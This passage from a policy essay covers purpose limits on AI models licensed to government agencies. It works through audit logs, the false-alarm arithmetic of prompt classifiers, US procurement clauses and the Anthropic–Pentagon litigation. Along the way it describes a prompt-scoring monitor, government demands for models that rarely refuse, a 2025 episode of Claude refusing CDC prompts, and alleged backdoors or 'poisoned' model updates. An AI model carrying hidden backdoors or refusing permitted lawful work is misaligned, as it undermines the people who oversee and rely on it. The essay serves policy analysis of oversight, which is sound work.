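The theory has practical lessons for drafting a licence. If the licence permits only listed purposes, an auditor can prove a violation by showing that none of them explains the logged actions. If it permits everything except a barred purpose, the auditor can sometimes prove compliance by showing that no good plan for that purpose would include those actions. But the auditor can't prove a violation of a ban this way, because the analyst may always have had another purpose in mind.

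Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors enforcing a ban should concentrate on logs that fit the barred purpose but no permitted one. This works only if few purposes are permitted. If a contract allows any lawful use except one, nearly every prompt fits some permitted purpose, so the auditor would have almost nothing to investigate.

The 2011 report concludes that, because motives are so easy to deny, organisations are justified in prohibiting conflicts of interest and separating duties, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. According to the report, many hospitals would probably forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices, or would require a second opinion. A licence could similarly forbid the foreign-intelligence unit to connect domestic data, or require someone outside the unit to approve any search for a person inside the country. A log can show whether analysts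 followed such rules. But the rules would also obstruct some legitimate work, such as tracing a foreign agent who lives in the country.

Running the algorithm on simulated logs beforehand can help people write these rules. Tschantz and colleagues tried this for doctors who can read the records of a whole region. For a patient whom the doctor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing, reading the record had to improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature would. A manager who can't imagine so large a benefit can forbid doctors to read the records of patients they don't expect to see. A developer and an agency could have the same argument about organisers and foreign agents before they sign, rather than after a lawyer has chosen a value for *p* that suits their case.

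### Why most alarms are false

No busy agency will build an MDP for every prompt. The realistic alternative is a classifier that flags suspicious prompts for a person to review, but such methods come without guarantees. An older proposal for databases would flag any query that looked unlike earlier queries with the same stated purpose. Tschantz and colleagues observe that it "lacks soundness and completeness", meaning that it can flag legitimate queries and miss improper ones.

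How much this matters depends on how rare the barred use is. Suppose an agency sends 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are barred. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the barred prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It then flags 950 prompts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8.7 per cent of its flags are right. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, checking them all takes more than 1,800 hours, roughly one person's working year.

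Catching more of the barred prompts would barely help. If a classifier caught all 1,000 with the same false-alarm rate, still only 9.1 per cent of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent instead would make nearly half the flags right.

The reviewer can also do better by looking at flags in groups. Suppose an engineer has connected a feed of domestic social media posts. Analysts send 2,000 prompts about it, and 800 of those are barred. With the same classifier, the flags divide like this:

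| Prompts | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the domestic feed | 760 | 12 | 98.4% |
| All others | 190 | 9,978 | 1.9% |
| Total | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

A reviewer who starts with the new feed finds most of the barred use in 772 flags and can leave more than 10,000 others for later.

Grouping by account can work just as well. Suppose the million prompts come from 1,000 accounts with 1,000 prompts each, and ten of those accounts each send 100 barred prompts. An innocent account will get about 10 flags by chance, while each of the ten will get about 104. If the reviewer investigates every account with more than 30 flags, the accounts investigated will almost certainly be those ten and no others.

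But this assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across accounts. An analyst who studies protest movements abroad might set off the classifier every day. If 20 innocent analysts had such jobs and produced 100 flags each, the reviewer would have 30 suspicious accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to innocent analysts.

Grouping by account fails if each of the 1,000 accounts sends one barred prompt, because the accounts all look alike. The unit as a whole would still produce 10,940 flags instead of the 10,000 expected if every prompt were innocent, an excess that chance alone would almost never cause. A reviewer who knew the classifier's false-alarm rate very precisely could conclude that something was wrong, but not who was responsible. The precision matters because a rate of 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would produce an even larger excess with no barred prompts at all.

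Function creep probably looks more like the spread-out case once a new practice is routine. It is easier to catch early, while it involves only a few accounts or one new data source. Grouping also requires the reviewer to know which account and which data each prompt came from. A developer may not know this even when it hosts the model, for example if an integrator's product sends every analyst's prompts through one shared login.

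The 95 per cent catch rate is also optimistic. When the same summarising prompt serves both purposes, a classifier can't tell from the text alone which purpose the analyst had. It can infer more from a series of prompts, because fewer innocent plans would explain the whole series.

### When a restriction deters

A restriction can work without catching every violation if the client expects violations to cost more than they are worth. The condition is

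*q* × *L* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of detection, *L* is the client's loss if someone detects the barred use, and *G* is its gain from that use. All three terms are unfavourable when the client is a state that classifies its own records.

Detection takes four steps. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the log records the barred use properly, a 50 per cent chance that a classifier or auditor then picks it out, a 50 per cent chance that the reviewer recognises it as barred, and a 10 per cent chance that the finding reaches somebody outside the agency who can act on it. Multiplying these invented figures gives a *q* of 2 per cent, so the loss would have to exceed 50 times the gain. Secrecy mainly affects the last step. If an outside body with its own access raised the chance of that step succeeding to 90 per cent, *q* would be 18 per cent and a loss of about six times the gain would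 be enough.

The loss is often small. A developer can cancel the contract, but if a competitor offers a similar model, the agency loses little more than the cost of switching. Fines don't work as they do against companies. In heise online's interview *AI models*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff called the existing maximum of 4 per cent of annual turnover a sensible benchmark for data protection fines because it grows with the company. A security agency has no turnover and would pay a fine with public money. Lawsuits aren't a reliable check either. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that violations of individual rights in this area are hard to prove, often do little damage in any single case and rarely reach court. Someone whom an agency has secretly profiled is even less able to sue.

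The gain is whatever the agency believes the profiles are worth. It tends to look largest during unrest or after an attack, when officials are also most willing to make exceptions. A developer can't do much about that, but technical purpose binding can reduce the gain, even without monitoring, by making the barred use slow or unreliable.

An audit may well deter an individual analyst from looking up a former partner, because the analyst's employer can read the log, dismiss them and refer them for prosecution. It does much less to deter monitoring that the employer has ordered.

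### Limiting the purpose of the model itself

All of these checks happen after the client has the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to apply earlier, by extending purpose limitation from personal data to trained models. Their argument depends on several premises, some of which fit a general-purpose language model better than others.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier start from the power that a trained model gives its owner. The voice model in their hospital example can detect depression in anyone whose voice is on a recording, including people who never took part in the research. The owner has this power even before using the model. In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), a German version of their argument, they respond to the objection that the law should punish harmful uses rather than possession. They argue that preventive law can restrict a danger before it causes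 harm, as long as the restriction is proportionate. Proportionality is easier to show for a depression detector than for a language model with many harmless uses.

Another premise is that a legal gap lets the hospital sell an insurer a model that contains no personal data. The German article places this gap at the transfer stage, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, generally covers training on personal data and applying the model to a particular person. According to the article, the EU's AI Act doesn't close the gap because it classifies systems largely by the purpose their provider declares and doesn't treat the transfer of a model as a risk. The gap may be smaller for language models that can repeat personal details from their training text, since the GDPR could then apply to the model itself.

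They also argue that individuals can't solve the problem through consent. A patient who agrees to help train the depression detector in effect decides for everyone it might later be used on. A job applicant who refuses to let an employer use it may not be hired. They therefore think a body under democratic control should decide which purposes are acceptable. This seems right for protesters, who have no say in a licence between a developer and an agency, but the state would be both the regulator and the client. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge in a footnote that the imbalance of power doesn't improve when the state uses such models, because states often work with private companies and already have power over their citizens.

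Their remaining premise, about trust, is that patients who give their data to medical research expect it to stay there and may stop volunteering if it ends up with insurers. This premise hardly applies to models trained on web text, because most of the people who wrote it never agreed to any training purpose.

Alongside their rule for models, they propose that developers should have to prove a dataset's original purpose before training on it, and keep to that purpose. Applied strictly, this data rule would rule out most general-purpose models. Hannah Ruschemeier, the legal scholar of the pair, told heise online that datasets are much harder to regulate than models and that there is no constitutional basis for regulating anonymised data. She thought large technology companies should have to prove where their data come from, but was "not particularly hopeful".

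The proposed procedure is more promising. Anyone who trains or reuses a model would have to assess its possible secondary uses, including unintended ones. If some of those uses were high-risk, the developer would register the model and its purposes in a public database. A supervisory authority would decide whether the developer could publish the model openly or could give others access only through its own servers.

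A general-purpose model has no single purpose to register, though. MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* raises a similar problem under the AI Act: if OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for screening CVs but exempted a few valuable clients, it is unclear whether the whole system would become high-risk or only those clients' use of it. Registering a purpose for each client would avoid this problem. The register would then be a public list of licences, which would make it much harder to renegotiate a licence in secret. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest building the register on the AI Act's institutions, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators would have to extend the register to military and security agencies, which are the most likely to resist it.

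Even with a public register, an auditor couldn't tell why an analyst sent a particular prompt. Hosted access would help more, because the developer would be responsible for admitting only clients and uses that fit the registered purpose, and it could check who was connecting even when it couldn't tell why. Claude Gov, as the Pentagon now uses it, would not meet that requirement, because Anthropic can't see the prompts or shut the model down.

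## What government AI contracts and licences say

The contract a developer signed is the first thing that determines what it can check and whether it can withdraw a model. Most of these contracts are secret. The public record consists of the developers' general usage policies, a US procurement clause that went through three versions in 2026, a few paragraphs that OpenAI chose to publish, and several hundred redacted pages that journalists obtained by suing the Pentagon.

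### Usage policies and their exceptions

A developer's public usage policy applies to all its customers unless a contract changes it. The developer can also rewrite the policy on its own, and some large companies have done so to accommodate government work. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies meant mainly to injure people in 2025, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts.

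Even while OpenAI's ban was in force, the Pentagon had access to the company's models through Microsoft, which held a licence to the technology and offered it on its Azure cloud service under different policies. TechRadar reports this arrangement and credits OpenAI employees with revealing it.

Anthropic has kept its public restrictions but made contractual exceptions for selected agencies, including one that allows foreign intelligence analysis. Such an exception is easier to audit than a repeal because it specifies the permitted purpose. But someone who reads only the public policy can't tell what a particular agency may do.

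Suppliers often limit what the government does with their products. When an agency buys commercial software on ordinary terms, the supplier's usage policy is the starting point, and the agency has to bargain for wider rights. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, explains this in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule

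On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed this starting point for the military in an AI strategy memo. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that this instruction covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Her reading fits the wording, since Hegseth wanted the models themselves to be free of constraints.

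Under this standard, surveillance law determines whether a foreign-intelligence unit may profile protesters, and the agency's own lawyers are the first to interpret it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that current laws against domestic mass surveillance have wide loopholes in practice, and that the Pentagon can change many of the existing rules whenever it likes. The Pentagon can do this with its own directives, but not with statutes.

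The argument for the standard is that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful acts a government may carry out. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said it was worrying for companies to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Tillipman answers that Congress and the courts should settle these questions. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can amend it without telling anyone.

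### A clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, can use. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and it overrode any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

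The ban on refusals had two limits. It did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces, so refusals that a developer had trained into the model could stay. However, the developer would apparently have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked lawful requests. The agency and the contractor could also agree to different licence terms for an individual order, so a developer could still ask for a ban on domestic monitoring, but it needed the agency's consent.

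The draft's data rules would have made misuse harder for a developer to detect. Logs counted as government data, which company staff could view only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. Checking whether an agency was profiling protesters would probably not have qualified. When the contract ended, the company had to delete everything unless the government directed otherwise. The agency would have received a detailed audit trail, including the sources the system retrieved and a summary of its intermediate steps. An inspector inside the agency could have used that trail to look for misuse, but the developer would have had very little evidence.

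After objections from industry, GSA published a new draft on 17 June, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the main change, which was that the government's new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order.

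The limits of such a licence depend on how the agency describes the work. An order for "translation of foreign-language documents" would not cover profiles of protest organisers, but an order for "analytical support" might.

GSA finalised the clause at the end of September 2026, issuing it as a class deviation, a change to its procurement rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Her account of the final text does not mention a return to the March licence.

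The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If the licence is limited to the ordered work, a developer's ban on domestic monitoring conflicts with the clause only when the agency's order includes such monitoring. In that case, the clause probably overrides the ban, unless the developer notices and refuses the order.

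The final text also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman had proposed a similar test for deciding which data deserve protection. Agencies have good reason to protect these records, because a foreign spy could learn a lot from them. But a developer would need the same records to notice that a translation unit had started asking about local activists.

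### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published part of it the next day. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to several limits. One forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring with some constraints. Another forbids use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other applicable law.

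After a public backlash, OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March. The parties had agreed on the changes but not yet formally signed them when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported them. The wording OpenAI published opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI says the contract now states explicitly what was already true. According to the company, the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and existing law, the contract and OpenAI's own safeguards are all obstacles to it. Critics focus on what particular phrases in the contract do not rule out.

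The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could simply reinforce the ban, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman prefers the second reading, because the contract defines its limits using laws that the Pentagon interprets. Anthropic had wanted a ban that also covered lawful surveillance.

However, the sentence about purchased data probably gives OpenAI the better argument on this point, at least on the published text. It prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans with "commercially acquired" personal information, which agencies can often buy lawfully. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, that sentence would add very little, and courts usually prefer a reading that gives every part of a contract some effect.

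Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could make the whole prohibition on domestic surveillance ineffective. Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarise thousands of intercepted foreign messages, and the summary includes a list of the Americans who wrote them. The agency could say that it never intended to monitor those people, and OpenAI would struggle to rebut this because the published text doesn't define domestic surveillance. The word is less of a problem if the analyst then asks for a profile of each American on the list, because that request is plainly deliberate. Tillipman proposes defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or requiring special handling whenever the model produces them.

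The new sentence on purchased data closes a gap in the February text, which did not mention data brokers. It bans deliberate tracking, "including through" purchased data, so it should also cover tracking with data that another agency handed over for free. But it covers only deliberate tracking, so an agency could buy phone locations to study foreign visitors and get Americans' records as well.

OpenAI says the deal excludes the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, but the contract language it quoted doesn't include that exclusion. Excluding an agency is easier to enforce than banning a purpose, since a hosting company can check which organisation an account belongs to. But military commands outside those agencies also have intelligence staff, and nothing in the published text stops them from passing on the model's answers.

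OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. If so, the contract is stricter than one that permits any lawful use, because it could forbid something that Congress later allowed. In her Washington Technology article, Tillipman finds limited support for this in the published text. The text dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which suggests one fixed version. The surveillance provisions refer more loosely to "applicable" directives, and the years attached to the statutes are only part of their names, so they don't show that a version is fixed. Astral Codex Ten says contracts don't usually freeze the law in this way, even if OpenAI meant this one to.

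The unpublished parts of the contract could settle whether it applies the law as it stood on a fixed date. Even if it does, government lawyers could still reinterpret the text of that law.

The company had released "only snippets" of the deal, as The Intercept (2026) complained in March, so outsiders can't rule out that an unreleased clause strengthens or cancels the published ones.

### What the released documents show

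The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit. They concern agreements worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and amendments to those agreements. The government heavily redacted many of the pages.

The unredacted parts describe a closer relationship than a software sale. The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, train its staff and forecast risks from future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on military missions and give them test datasets. Both sides aimed to refine the models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A developer in this position may know far more about its client's plans than an ordinary supplier, but it also has more to lose by objecting.

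Later versions of the contracts added new deliverables, and the government redacted their descriptions. The parties agreed to these changes, so they count as renegotiation, but the public can't tell whether the new work was a modest extension or a different kind of use.

The Pentagon also reached follow-up deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI for classified networks. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this doesn't show that their terms are weaker.

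The most disputed phrase, "minimal refusal rates", is in a version of the OpenAI contract labelled P00003, where it describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are models for national security. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase, that the Pentagon removed it, and that The Intercept received an earlier draft.

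The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said the document was not final. The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to such language, while the Pentagon's spokesman denied only that the phrase is in any "active" contract. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all its text. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse, but without the signed version, they don't show whether OpenAI ever promised one.

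### How the agency buys the model

A developer's rights also depend on the type of purchase. Tillipman describes several common routes in her Washington Technology article:

| Type of purchase | Where the limits on use come from | Effect on a ban on domestic monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial purchase | The supplier's standard terms | Applies unless the supplier agrees to drop it |
| AI added to existing office software | The agreement for that software | Hard to change without reopening the whole deal |
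| Order through GSA's schedule of suppliers | Terms that GSA negotiated for all agencies | Applies if GSA accepted it and it doesn't conflict with the new clause |
| Negotiated federal contract | Bargaining under the federal procurement rules | Depends on what the parties agree, usually slowly |
| Other transaction | Bargaining outside most of those rules | Depends on what the parties agree, as do the remedies |

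An "other transaction" is an agreement for research, prototypes and some production that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. The four agreements of July 2025 took this form. In March 2026 Tillipman pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed what kind of contract its classified deal was. Documents obtained by The Intercept describe that deal as a new version of the 2025 agreement, which suggests it is also an other transaction.

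The developer may have no contract with the agency. Claude, for example, runs on classified networks partly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. When an integrator such as Palantir supplies the model, the restrictions may be in the integrator's commercial agreement with the developer. If the agency breaks a rule that appears only in that agreement, the developer's complaint is against the integrator. The developer can require the integrator to include the same restriction in its contract with the agency, but the integrator then has to enforce it against an important client.

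Small integrators have a different problem. In its analysis of the March draft of the GSA clause, the law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to guarantee that its AI supplier met every requirement, although its only agreement with that supplier was a standard, non-negotiable online form.

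### What a developer can do about a breach

If a developer learned that the foreign-intelligence unit was profiling protesters, in clear breach of the licence, the Contract Disputes Act would govern its claim under an ordinary federal contract. The developer would usually have to keep supplying the model during the dispute, and might itself be in breach if it cut off access. If it won months or years later, it would normally receive money.

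Contract damages are a poor remedy here because they compensate the party that sues, and the developer may have lost little or nothing. The harm fell on the protesters, who aren't parties to the contract and generally can't enforce it. As Tillipman points out, a restriction that merely repeats the law still adds something. OpenAI couldn't sue over a violation of someone else's constitutional rights, but it could complain that the government had broken a promise to OpenAI.

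Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, so the parties can copy the Act's procedures, choose arbitration or agree on another way to settle disputes. A developer could negotiate a right to suspend service as soon as it suspects a barred use, without waiting for a ruling. This would be more useful than a larger claim for damages. But the Pentagon can also insist on a contract without such a right, and because the texts are secret, outsiders don't know whether the companies obtained one.

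Termination comes too late to prevent a breach. If the developer has handed the model over, termination ends the client's right to use it, but the model will keep running until the client stops it. The government may not want to stop using it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend on Claude, and that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

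The Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main provisions Congress has to renew periodically, may provide such a power. It was designed to let the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without safeguards is a product it doesn't supply, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. The government could reply that it is ordering the same model and that the restrictions are only paperwork. This reply is stronger against a contractual ban than against a safeguard inside the model, because removing the safeguard takes engineering work. The courts do not seem to have decided the question.

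Another federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, limits what patent and copyright owners can do when the government uses their work without permission. They can sue the government for compensation but can't get an order to stop the use. Contractors acting for the government with its consent have the same protection.

Section 1498 could apply if using a model outside its licence infringed a copyright or patent. Copyright may protect the software around a model, but it is uncertain whether it protects the weights, because a training process rather than a human author produces them. The statute doesn't cover trade secrets or simple breaches of contract, and it doesn't entitle the government to receive a model or to have a hosted service kept running. Once a developer has handed over its model, § 1498 mainly removes one possible way to get a court to stop the barred use.

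### When the safety stack blocks a lawful use

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack under its agreement with the Pentagon, which also lets the Pentagon use the model for all lawful purposes. The published terms don't settle who is right if a classifier blocks a request that the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful.

Each side can cite some of the text. The permission for lawful use also refers to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that these include its classifiers. The Pentagon could answer that the protocols are its own, and that the same sentence mentions "operational requirements". Hegseth's January memo supports the Pentagon, and under the March draft of the GSA clause the supplier would have lost this argument, at least for civilian agencies. Tillipman finds it ironic that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits and then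 accepted an arrangement that seems to give OpenAI considerable operational control.

Until someone resolves the dispute, whoever operates the safety stack has the practical advantage. If the limit is purely contractual, the agency can go ahead and the developer has to seek a remedy afterwards, whereas a block on a hosted model stops the request and leaves the agency to complain. This is the main reason to think OpenAI's arrangement could be stronger than its contract language suggests.

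The government has faster options than a lawsuit, however. It can end most federal contracts for its own convenience, and the final GSA clause lets it suspend use of a model at any time. It can also switch to a competitor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. So even a developer with full legal control over its classifiers might loosen them to keep the contract.

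### Open-weight licences

An agency can avoid much of this bargaining by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Some of these models come with restrictions, such as Meta's Llama models, whose licence incorporates a usage policy that bars military and espionage uses. In November 2024, however, Meta announced it was making them available to American national security agencies. Other developers release weights under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, which don't restrict what people use the software for.

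Licence restrictions on use may be hard to enforce because a developer that hands over a model's weights can neither see how the agency uses its copy nor take it back. An agency that got its copy from somebody else may never have accepted the licence. A developer that has published the weights can no longer claim them as a trade secret, and copyright may not cover them because a machine produced them. Even if a copyright claim against the US government succeeded, the developer would receive compensation under 28 U.S.C. § 1498 but could not get a court order to stop the use.

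Licence restrictions can still have some influence on companies that plan to comply. Large integrators have lawyers who read licences, and a company that sells to many customers may not want a public dispute with a major developer. The restrictions have very little influence on an agency that works in secret and has already decided not to comply.

The GSA clause makes it somewhat harder for civilian agencies to switch models. Prime contractors must apply its rules on foreign control of AI suppliers to models with only published weights, but not to fully open models, whose developers also publish their code and training data. An agency that wants to avoid a developer's terms may therefore be unable to use some foreign open-weight models through a GSA contract, but the rules don't stop it from choosing an American model with an unrestricted licence.

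## The court record of the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In 2026 a contractual ban on domestic surveillance came before two federal courts after Anthropic refused to drop it and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. The lawsuits made public some facts that companies and agencies usually keep private, including how much Anthropic could see or control of the Pentagon's use of Claude, and what the company lost by refusing.

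### From the first contracts to the designations

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. The companies whose platforms carried Claude Gov had agreed to these terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so any breach claim would probably have been against them.

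For most of this period, the government did not treat the restrictions as a security problem. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and the Pentagon's files show no concern before March 2026 that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

The conflict began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. In December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, began exchanging draft contract language by email. They continued after Hegseth's January memo adopted any lawful use as the department's policy.

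Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

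About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of them, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

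Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the other measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation on 8 April. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict.

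### What Anthropic could see and stop

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August 2026, relying largely on undisputed facts. She described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy that customers accept.

Claude Gov has only one part of the second layer, the monitor that scores prompts but cannot block them. Anthropic cannot read the scores, but someone on the government's side presumably can, which would make the monitor useful for an internal audit. Anthropic also cannot see the prompts and has no technical means of enforcing the third layer, the usage policy, which is why Lin called that layer purely contractual.

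Michael had described something very different in a memo of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. The government's files did not explain how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic's head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, gave the court a detailed account of why it couldn't:

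- A deployed model is static. It does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down.
- Anthropic cannot update a model in place as it could conventional software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one.
- The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before anyone can use it, with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

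The government did not contest this account. By late March Michael was writing only about the danger of future updates, and the government's lawyers later said real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued that Anthropic might "poison" a new version before delivering it. Lin answered that many suppliers could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. The Pentagon had also said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, but it did not claim to have found any.

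The developer cannot access a model running on the Pentagon's classified network. This protects the Pentagon from sabotage by its supplier, but it also prevents the developer from blocking barred uses, so the surveillance ban has no technical enforcement.

Training is the only layer of restriction that can stay with the model wherever it is deployed. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave training much more weight than Lin did. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped tasks requested by government users "on more than one occasion". Lin's order describes one such incident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency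 was unhappy with the result.

Anthropic also trains Claude on written principles, which include respect for privacy and political freedom. A model with that training might refuse an explicit request to profile protesters, but it has less reason to refuse a request to summarise a discussion thread and list the people in it. The Pentagon tests each model before accepting it, so it could reject one whose refusals it disliked.

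Anthropic asked about one use of Claude. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the model's role in a military operation while talking to a software company that supplied the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit described this as a dispute over whether the contractual prohibitions covered an ongoing overseas operation. Lin found that the government's files did not explain what the executive was worried about. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the use, and before the designations Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

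That conversation suggests that a developer who cannot see the prompts learns of possible violations by talking to an integrator. It also suggests that asking is risky, because Michael listed the executive's question among his reasons for the designation, and the D.C. Circuit counted the resulting uncertainty in the government's favour.

### No test of a breach

Lin made no finding on whether the Pentagon ever used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and her order records no allegation that it did. The D.C. Circuit did not cite a breach among its reasons for upholding the designation either. Both cases were about whether the government could exclude a supplier over the supplier's terms, so the judges did not need to ask what analysts had done with the model.

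The Pentagon may have kept to the ban, perhaps because it had no wish to do what the ban covered, or it may have broken the ban without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic did not complain, but this is weak evidence that the Pentagon complied, since the company could not see the prompts or the risk scores.

The dispute did test renegotiation, the last of the five routes by which a licence to sort foreign documents might end up being used to profile protesters. Anthropic refused to renegotiate the surveillance ban, so it stayed in the company's terms. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and it reached its agreement with OpenAI on the day of the deadline. A developer can therefore keep a restriction on its own model without limiting how the client uses other developers' models.

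### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The government's main argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide what the military may do with the tools it buys, and that a company's unelected executives should not add further limits. The armed forces answer to the president and follow laws passed by Congress. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

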